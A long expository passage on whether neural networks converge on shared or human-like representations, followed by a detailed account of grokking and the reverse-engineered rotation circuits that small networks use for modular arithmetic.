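Two related claims are about similarities among networks only. The first is *universality*, Olah and colleagues' conjecture that different networks form similar features and circuits. They found a few features, such as curve detectors, in several image classifiers. The unexpected neurons that respond to fine detail beside smooth blur also appeared in several networks, which supports the claim that networks converge with each other but not that they converge on human concepts.

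Other researchers use *model stitching* to test whether parts of different networks are interchangeable. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, and check whether the combination still works. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2015 that it often does, even when the networks were trained on different collections of photographs. They also found that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and similar patterns, so their interchangeability is only weak evidence that networks share concepts such as "cat".

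The second, bolder claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained with different aims, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. They may also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

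They also prove convergence for an idealised world. They consider *contrastive* learners, networks trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For such a network, the ideal similarity between two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If two things occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The probabilities for pictures and descriptions are then identical, so a vision model and a language model should arrive at the same similarities. In reality many descriptions fit one picture, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

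### Measuring whether two networks agree

Researchers compare two networks by how each one arranges a set of items, because differences in the number and layout of neurons usually rule out a neuron-by-neuron comparison. Each network turns every item into a list of numbers, and items with similar lists are neighbours. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* that Huh and colleagues used is the average share of an item's neighbours that two networks have in common.

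Here is an invented example with five items and one neighbour each. The vision model gets pictures and the language model gets captions.

| Item | Nearest item in the vision model | Nearest item in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Tiger | Tiger |
| Tiger | Cat | Cat |
| Taxi | Bus | Bus |
| Bus | Taxi | Taxi |
| Banana | Taxi (both are yellow) | Tiger (both are tropical) |

The models agree on four items out of five, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on which items are nearest to each other, so it would still be 0.8 if the language model had placed the cat and the tiger twice as far apart but still nearest to each other.

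Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models using ten nearest neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and unrelated models would score about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement, with noise lowering the score, or poor agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker models did.

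### The criticisms of 2026

Four papers in 2026 disputed what these scores show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some scores rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity to measure. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises the best score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeating the whole procedure many times, and rescaling the scores so that a typical chance result counted as zero.

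Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, so it depends on how far apart items are as well as on which items are near each other. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on an overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

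*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether even the neighbourhoods match. In the table above, the taxi and the bus match partly because the table has so few alternatives. With thousands more vehicles, the vision model might place the taxi next to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might place it next to another taxi. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

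The score between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the items. The models therefore agree on broad categories but order the items within a category differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On reasoning benchmarks, the stronger recent models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues had reported, and their agreement with vision models levelled off.

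You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger's team had changed both the scale of the comparison and the use of distances, because their local measure ignored distances and their global measures did not. To build a global measure that ignored distances, they linked all the items in each network into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

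*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the newest reply, argues that the studies disagree largely because they apply tests of different strength. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the local test. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction by Gröger's team can by itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider it an open question whether models converge on an overall layout.

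They attribute Koepke's drop at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the item and harder for models to agree on. Koepke and colleagues would largely accept this, because they enlarged the collection to get a finer test. Pairs of models of the same kind can pass such a test, so the finer disagreement between vision and language models seems real. The second view is still tenable if it is limited to the claim that networks share broad categories, which is much weaker than the claim that they share a model of reality.

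*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further objection, arguing that even perfect similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. If a network responds the same way to cats and to foxes at dusk, the response could stand for "cat", with occasional errors, or for "cat or fox at dusk", with none. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Goodman's emeralds raise a similar difficulty. A network that tracks "green" and one that tracks "grue" (green if examined before some future date, blue otherwise) could arrange every emerald examined so far identically.

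### Do networks group objects as people do?

Agreement among networks supports the second view only if the networks also agree with people. The largest test of this uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. Researchers showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 participants made 4.7 million such judgements. To test a network on the same task, researchers use its internal numbers to compute how similar each pair of pictures is, and take the object outside the most similar pair as its choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and even an ideal model could match them only about two thirds of the time, because people often disagree with one another.

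Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this test on many vision models in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023). A network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and task had a much larger effect. This counts against the second view, which predicts that larger and better networks will match people more closely. The networks also represented some human concepts, such as food and animals, better than others, such as royal or sports-related objects.

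Language models look closer to people than image classifiers do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Changde Du and colleagues collected millions of odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. They summarised each model's choices, and people's, with 66 dimensions. Most of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, for example "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the models' overall arrangements of the objects strongly resembled the human one. Florian Mahner and colleagues compared people with an image classifier in 2025 and found that the classifier's dimensions were mainly visual, while people's were mainly about what the objects are.

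Both models in Du's study had learned from text in which people describe these objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used a similar task to compare more than 70 language models. Models with extra training to follow instructions were among the closest to people, while the number of weights had little effect, so the similarity seems to depend more on training than on size.

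A stricter test is to match the two arrangements without any labels. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) treats the human judgements and a network's internal numbers as two maps of the same 1,854 objects. An algorithm aligns the maps using only the distances between objects within each, and the researchers check whether the strawberry on one map, for example, lands on the strawberry on the other. Networks trained on images with captions matched individual objects well. Networks trained on images alone matched them poorly, though their clusters still reflected people's broad categories. The image-only result resembles the coarse agreement between vision and language models, and the difference between the two kinds of network suggests that much of the finer match comes from the captions, which people wrote.

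People have no single fixed arrangement of concepts either, because what they count as similar changes with the setting. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) starts from this observation and makes the network's comparisons depend on a context image, which brings its choices closer to people's. It also describes earlier work in which researchers adjusted networks to match human similarity judgements. The adjusted networks often did better at other tasks, such as learning a new category from a few examples. This supports the second view, since human concepts seem useful for generalising. But if networks that generalise well arrived at those concepts anyway, the adjustment should have added little.

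### Do networks and people err on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and make completely different mistakes. To measure this, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced *error consistency* in 2020. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of images right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. The score is

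κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If they in fact agree on 84% of images, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Unrelated errors give a κ of 0, and identical patterns of error give a κ of 1.

Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of different designs made very similar errors, but the consistency between the networks' errors and people's was little above chance. This is probably the clearest case of networks converging with one another but not with people.

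In 2021 Geirhos and a larger team repeated the comparison with about 85,000 human judgements of distorted or unusual images, such as sketches and silhouettes. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the image sets. Training on much more data often made networks' errors more like people's, as the second view would predict, but the errors still differed substantially. In 2025 Thomas Klein and colleagues re-examined such results with proper error bars. They found that many of the reported differences between networks could have been due to chance, but the general difference between networks and people remained.

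### Other explanations for convergence

Networks may come to resemble each other or people because they learn from data shaped by human choices, rather than because they have found the world's natural summaries. Most of them learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. People photograph cats more often than patches of soil, and they put the cat in the middle of the picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry, that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

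A shared design could also produce agreement before any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA to compare language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864. The paper concludes that training makes the models less similar, and that much of their similarity comes from their shared design. That may be too strong, since chance can inflate CKA scores. Networks with random weights may also just pass on similarities already in the input, because two sentences with the same words produce similar numbers in any network. Either way, a high score between trained networks is weak evidence that they learned similar things until someone has compared it with the score for untrained ones.

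The choice of test items also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare people with capable systems that learned from data no person had selected. Game-playing programs that learn only from their own games are the nearest existing case, though they also raise the separate question of what happens when a system exceeds human ability.

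### Senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that when two learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however good it is at learning. Honeybees distinguish the dances they use to signal where flowers are, while people needed years of study to understand them.

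Bees and people differ in many ways, so the post adds a game in which two players differ only in their goal. Each player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can flip one pixel at a time. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both need short programs, the first will find the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" useful, and the second will find "rim" and "middle" useful. The post concludes that convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, and that with so many conditions the hypothesis is close to trivial.

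The game is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board starts in a random state each time. No pixel carries information about any other, so a natural latent has nothing to summarise, and the halves and the rim come entirely from the scoring rules. One reader commented that if both players shared one board, each would have to predict the other, and both would need all four concepts.

Experiments with animals are harder to dismiss. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe a study by Ben Vermaercke and colleagues in which people and rats learned from the same examples to sort stimuli into two categories. A simple rule about a single property was enough in one version, while the other required combining two properties. With enough training, both species learned both versions equally well. On new examples, rats did about as well on either version, but people did much worse when they had to combine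 properties, apparently because people rely too heavily on simple rules. Some human concepts may therefore reflect the habits of human learners more than the structure of the world.

One defender of the hypothesis replied to the post that learners need roughly the same surroundings, but not the same senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once their science had advanced far enough. The defender also accepted that a system could do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but argued that this would take so much computation that hardly any capable system would work that way. Another defender noted that cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits, and argued that distance is the natural concept and the choice of unit is a convention. This fits the coarse agreement in the experiments, but it also makes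 the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because almost any disagreement about detail could count as a convention.

The first defender still maintained that systems with different goals should converge, as long as the goals reward general-purpose ability and the systems have acquired it. A failure to converge under those conditions would count strongly against the hypothesis, which makes it testable. A narrow or weak system, however, may use only some of the natural abstractions. An image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes is narrow, so its un-human errors are very weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the curve detectors and shared neighbourhoods found in such classifiers are very weak evidence for it. Large language models are better test cases because they are far more general, but they learned from human writing, so both sides would expect them to agree with people.

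## Third view: unfamiliar mechanisms can be decoded, as grokking shows

People may be able to work out what a network computes even when it shares few of their concepts. The best evidence comes from small networks that do modular, or clock-face, arithmetic. These networks add in a way that few people would think of, but researchers have reduced the method to a short formula and tested that formula against the networks' weights.

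### An accidental discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table gave the result of dividing x by y modulo 97 for every pair of numbers. The researchers trained a network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols stood for numbers.

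The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights once. Its accuracy on the other entries stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly perfect by about a million. Engineers would normally have stopped much earlier, because a network that has memorised its training data rarely gets better at handling new data. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team noticed the jump only because a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. They named it "grokking", after a word coined by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines the word as an alien form of deep understanding.

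The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point of data removed when training on about 25% to 30% of the table lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together.

Power and colleagues also found a clue to the mechanism. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

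### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle was for. They trained a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it also got nearly all the other pairs right. They then reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it worked as follows:

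1. *Turn each number into an angle.* Picture a dial with p evenly spaced marks, where p is 113 in this network. The number a sits at the angle 2πa/p, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It does this on several dials at once. On the dial with *frequency* k, every angle is k times as large, so a sits at 2πka/p.
2. *Add the angles.* If A and B are the angles of the two inputs on one dial, the network computes the cosine and sine of their sum from two identities of school trigonometry:

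   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn leads back to the same place, so the numbers wrap round automatically.
3. *Score every possible answer.* Each candidate c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate.
4. *Add up the scores from all the dials.* The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

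With p = 7, the sum 3 + 6 is 9, which wraps round to 2. On the dial with k = 1, the marks are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the mark for 2. The first identity gives the cosine of this angle as (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78), or about −0.22. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
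|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one dial, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. The second dial places those neighbours further from the right answer, so the gap widens when the two dials' scores are added: the right answer scores 2 and its neighbours score 0.40.

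The extra dials matter more when p is large. With p = 113, a single dial would give the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998, almost a tie. The network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

This way of adding is unfamiliar to people, but Nanda told Quanta Magazine that it makes a lot of sense for a network, which is "built out of linear algebra".

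### Checking the formula against the network

Getting the right sums from a formula doesn't show that the network uses it, since ordinary addition gives the same sums. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the formula's parts inside the network. They broke down the weights that represent the input numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present, and later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network's scores for all candidate answers on all input pairs were close to a weighted sum of the five predicted cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

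The researchers also tested how changing the network affected its error. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the already tiny error by 3% and changed none of the answers. When the researchers blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons should affect the answer, the network did worse than if it had given every candidate the same score.

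These interventions are stronger evidence than the waves alone, because a network could contain waves that it does not use. The task is also small enough that researchers can check a proposed formula on every pair, whereas nobody can test a formula for an image classifier on all possible photographs.

### Gradual progress under a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they looked for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five key frequencies are kept in its scores, and it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised its training pairs hardly needs these frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means it has begun to use the rotation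 circuit even for pairs it had memorised.

The measures divide the training run into three phases:

- *Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.* The network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.* Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test errors barely move.
- *Clean-up, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.* The network loses its memorising parts, and the test error suddenly drops.

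So most of the new mechanism was in place before the jump. Test accuracy presumably stayed low because the memorising parts were still adding wrong scores on pairs outside the training data. Someone who watched only the test results would have seen no progress for 8,000 epochs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that researchers usually derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues could not have used theirs to predict the jump, because they learned which five frequencies to track only after training. They also had no general way to tell when a jump would happen.

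### Why generalisation comes after memorisation

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a network keeps changing after it has memorised its training data because of *weight decay*, a common part of training that penalises large weights. Giving the right answers higher scores still reduces the training error slightly, but this normally takes larger weights, and weight decay pushes all the weights towards zero. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces high scores from small weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues call such a circuit *efficient*.

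A memorising circuit has to store every training pair, so it needs more weight as pairs are added, while a general circuit that computes the sum needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. If both developed at the same speed, the network would generalise from the start.

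The argument implies that the two circuits are equally efficient at some critical amount of data. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that they believed nobody had reported. The first, "ungrokking", is a return to memorising when a network that has already generalised continues training on a small enough part of the data. They confirmed it on modular addition and other tasks. As they had also predicted, the remaining accuracy depended sharply on the amount of data but not on the strength of weight decay. The second, "semi-grokking", is a late jump to middling accuracy when the amount of data is close to critical. The theory allowed for this effect but did not require it. It was harder to produce, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that ended at 83%.

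Successful predictions of this kind are good evidence for the account, but it is incomplete. Grokking can happen without weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in the division run that was their main example. Nanda's networks, by contrast, generalised only with weight decay or some similar pressure. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may also favour efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking usually takes much longer without weight decay.

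The starting weights also matter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this finding to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay by changing the network's design. One change forced the network's internal lists of numbers to keep a fixed length, so only their direction could carry information. Training and test accuracy on modular addition and multiplication then rose together, and the networks still used waves, so the unfamiliar method does not require the delay. The same change failed completely on rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters and networks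 need a different kind of solution.

Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks. This supports the third view, since a simpler mechanism should be easier to decode. But weight decay penalizes large weights, and a circuit with small weights may still be hard for a person to describe.

### Where the frequencies come from

Nanda and colleagues identified the waves and the identities but did not explain how hundreds of imperfect neurons combine to give clean answers, or why training produces waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer both questions for a simpler two-layer network. Most of their experiments used p = 23 and 512 neurons.

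In the trained network, each neuron's weights follow a wave of one frequency. Each neuron adds to the scores the useful cosine from step 3, which peaks at the right answer, along with some unwanted waves. The position of the unwanted waves depends on the neuron's *phase*, the point where its own wave starts. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, so most of the unwanted waves cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters.

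The cancellation is not complete. For an idealised network that uses every frequency equally, they proved that the scores, up to a common scale, are

- p/2 − 1 for the right answer,
- p/4 − 1 for twice either input,
- −1 for everything else.

This assumes that the two inputs differ. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 2.5. The wrong answers 6 (which is 3 + 3) and 5 (which is 6 + 6, wrapped round) get 0.75, and the other candidates get −1. The right answer always gets the highest score, and the two runners-up are the errors that such a network would be most likely to make.

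The frequencies come from a competition inside each neuron. At the start, the random weights of a neuron contain a little of every frequency. Let α be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the phases of the two. Early in training they change at the rates

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D itself shrinks towards zero. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its phases match, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. Which frequency a neuron ends up with is thus largely a matter of the random numbers it started with.

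He and colleagues also describe grokking as a contest between weight decay and reducing the error, but they divide it into different stages from Nanda's. The network first memorises with an untidy mixture of waves. Then both forces together strengthen each neuron's main frequency and remove the others, and the test error drops sharply. In the last stage, weight decay dominates and slowly tidies up what is left. While memorising, the network first learns pairs whose mirror image (6 + 3 for 3 + 6) is also in the training set, and temporarily gets the remaining training pairs wrong.

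The network's neurons apply a non-linear rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The analysis implies that the network depends only on a certain symmetric part of this rule. To test this, the researchers replaced the rule after training with one that takes the absolute value or one that squares the number. Both have the symmetric part, and the network still got every pair right. With cubing, which lacks it, accuracy fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would give.

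The proofs cover less than the experiments. Most of them assume the squaring rule, although He and colleagues extend part of the analysis to the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The analysis of how the waves develop also assumes training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen examples to generalise to. The explanation of grokking therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Multiplication in another basis

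Modular multiplication at first looked like a counterexample to the third view. Transformers grok it, but when researchers broke the weights down into waves, they found all frequencies at similar strength. The network seemed to have no compact mechanism like the one for addition.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that earlier analyses put the numbers in the wrong order. In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the sequence repeats. With the numbers in this order, a simple wave rises and falls once over the six exponents.

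| Exponent | Power of 3, modulo 7 | Value of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Every number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once, so each has its own exponent, called its *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 corresponds to adding their exponents. For 2 × 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7. This matches the ordinary calculation, since 2 × 6 = 12 = 7 + 5. If the sum of the exponents is 6 or more, it wraps round by subtracting 6. For 6 × 4, the exponents 3 and 4 add up to 7, which wraps round to 1, and 3¹ = 3 is 24 modulo 7.

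Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and a network can do this by rotation if it places each number on the dial by its exponent. Someone who listed the numbers from 1 to 6 would not see the wave, because its values in that order are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which look like noise.

Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as Nanda's to multiply modulo 113, and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unevenly strength is spread over the frequencies. It is 0 if all are equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate.

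| Measure | Ordinary order | Order by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the input weights | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 4 |
| Neurons devoted to a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns describe the same network. The earlier reports that it used all frequencies were correct in the chosen basis but misleading about how complicated the mechanism is. At least some of the strangeness people see in networks therefore comes from the tools used to study them.

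Nguyen found the same structure for ten different primes. For the prime 113, it appeared in about 80% of runs with different random starting weights. The remaining runs are unexplained. The evidence is also less complete than Nanda's because it comes from patterns in the weights and neurons, not from experiments that remove or replace them.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took renaming further in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They started from the table for addition modulo 97 and scrambled the names of the numbers at random, separately for the two inputs and the answer. As a polynomial, x + y has two terms, while the scrambled version shown in the paper has 9,118. For comparison, they built equally complicated tables that were not renamed addition. All 30 runs on scrambled addition generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100%. All 24 runs on the comparison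 tables memorised the training entries and got less than 0.2% of the others right. The length of a rule's formula in one notation is evidently a poor guide to whether a network can learn the rule.

They also proved two general results about large tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. If the table has the same kind of structure as addition, every solution that fits the training entries with the smallest possible weights will be almost perfectly accurate on the rest. No learner can reliably fill in the missing entries of a random table, so a network that does fill in a table's missing entries reliably must be using some regularity in that table.

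But neither result shows how to find that regularity, or that people would recognise it. Nguyen did not have to search for the right order, because discrete logarithms are standard mathematics. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that multiplication modulo a prime is addition with the numbers relabelled. For 97 scrambled symbols there are about 10¹⁵² possible orders, far too many to try. A plot of the network's weights would probably still reveal a circle, and researchers could read the order from it, but only because they know what a circle means. A structure nobody had studied might look like noise in every basis they tried, and a mechanism need not be simple in any basis.

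### Selecting a solution by the learning rule

While the basis affects how a finished mechanism looks, the training method affects which mechanism the network learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared *learning rules* on addition modulo 31. A learning rule consists of a method for working out how each neuron should change to reduce the error and an optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes. All the networks fitted the training data, but with several rules they only memorised it, and their accuracy on the test pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. One of these rules was feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random connections.

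All the rules that led to generalisation produced the same rotation algorithm, but they used very different numbers of neurons to do it. Standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron, the number rose to 254 and average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Weight decay is again involved, because a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to counteract the decay of its weights.

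The spread-out circuit survives the random loss of neurons better. But when the researchers deleted neurons starting with the least used, they could remove 62% from the concentrated circuit and keep accuracy above 90%, compared with 20% from the spread-out one. The concentrated circuit also adapted to subtraction faster, taking 640 epochs against 1,540, mostly because it had idle neurons available. A new network needed 1,410. Both addition networks learned multiplication more slowly than a new network did, which makes sense if the numbers have to be in a different order on the dial.

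The size of a circuit depends partly on the training run. Finding a mechanism in 30 neurons does not show that the task needs only 30, and a mechanism spread over a whole layer may be no more complicated. In these experiments the learning rule determined whether the network generalised and how widely it spread the computation, but it did not produce a second general method. The researchers checked the algorithm only for modular addition, so on other tasks the learning rule may have more effect on which method the network learns.

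### Addition with pictures

The experiments so far used clean symbols as inputs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, tried addition with pictures. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Handwritten letters from A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the researchers trained the model to take pictures of two letters and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. They put each pair and its mirror image both in the training set or both in the test set, so the model could not succeed just by swapping the inputs.

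With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked. Its internal numbers were concentrated on four frequencies, and it combined them using the same two trigonometric identities as Nanda's transformer. The identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation in the relevant signals.

With 256 different pictures of each letter, the original design never generalised, even when the researchers widened it. It reached 94% on unseen pairs after they added a layer that sorted the pictures by letter before the arithmetic. The new model did the arithmetic in the early steps and only improved the drawing in the later ones. The researchers showed this by replacing the half-finished image with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. Early on, the model could correct it to the right answer, but from about step 20 of 50 it only cleaned up the wrong letter. The waves inside the model faded at about the same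 point.

So the rotation method does not depend on symbolic inputs or on a network that picks its answer from a list. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond modular addition.

### Known mathematics as a guide

All these successes involved tasks that mathematicians had understood long before anyone trained a network on them. Fourier analysis is the standard tool for anything that repeats in a cycle, so it was natural to try it on modular addition. Kim and colleagues went further and used the identities from Nanda's work as a template for what to look for in the diffusion model. This does not make their finding less true, but it made the search much easier. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses two-layer networks without assuming prior knowledge of the Fourier circuit, though the task is still modular addition.

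Even there, decoding does not always succeed. A team at MIT examined many networks trained on modular addition and could interpret only about 40% of the algorithms they found. These were versions of Nanda's "clock" or of a related "pizza" method. Ziming Liu, a team member, told Quanta Magazine that in those cases "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret". If he is right, the famous examples make networks look easier to interpret than they are.

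Tasks without a neat theory are a harder test. Power and colleagues trained a network on an operation that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. The operation fits no single standard structure, yet the network generalised. It only memorised x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. Networks can evidently learn some rules made of separate pieces, and a rule with many more pieces might be accurate even if nobody could write down a formula for it.

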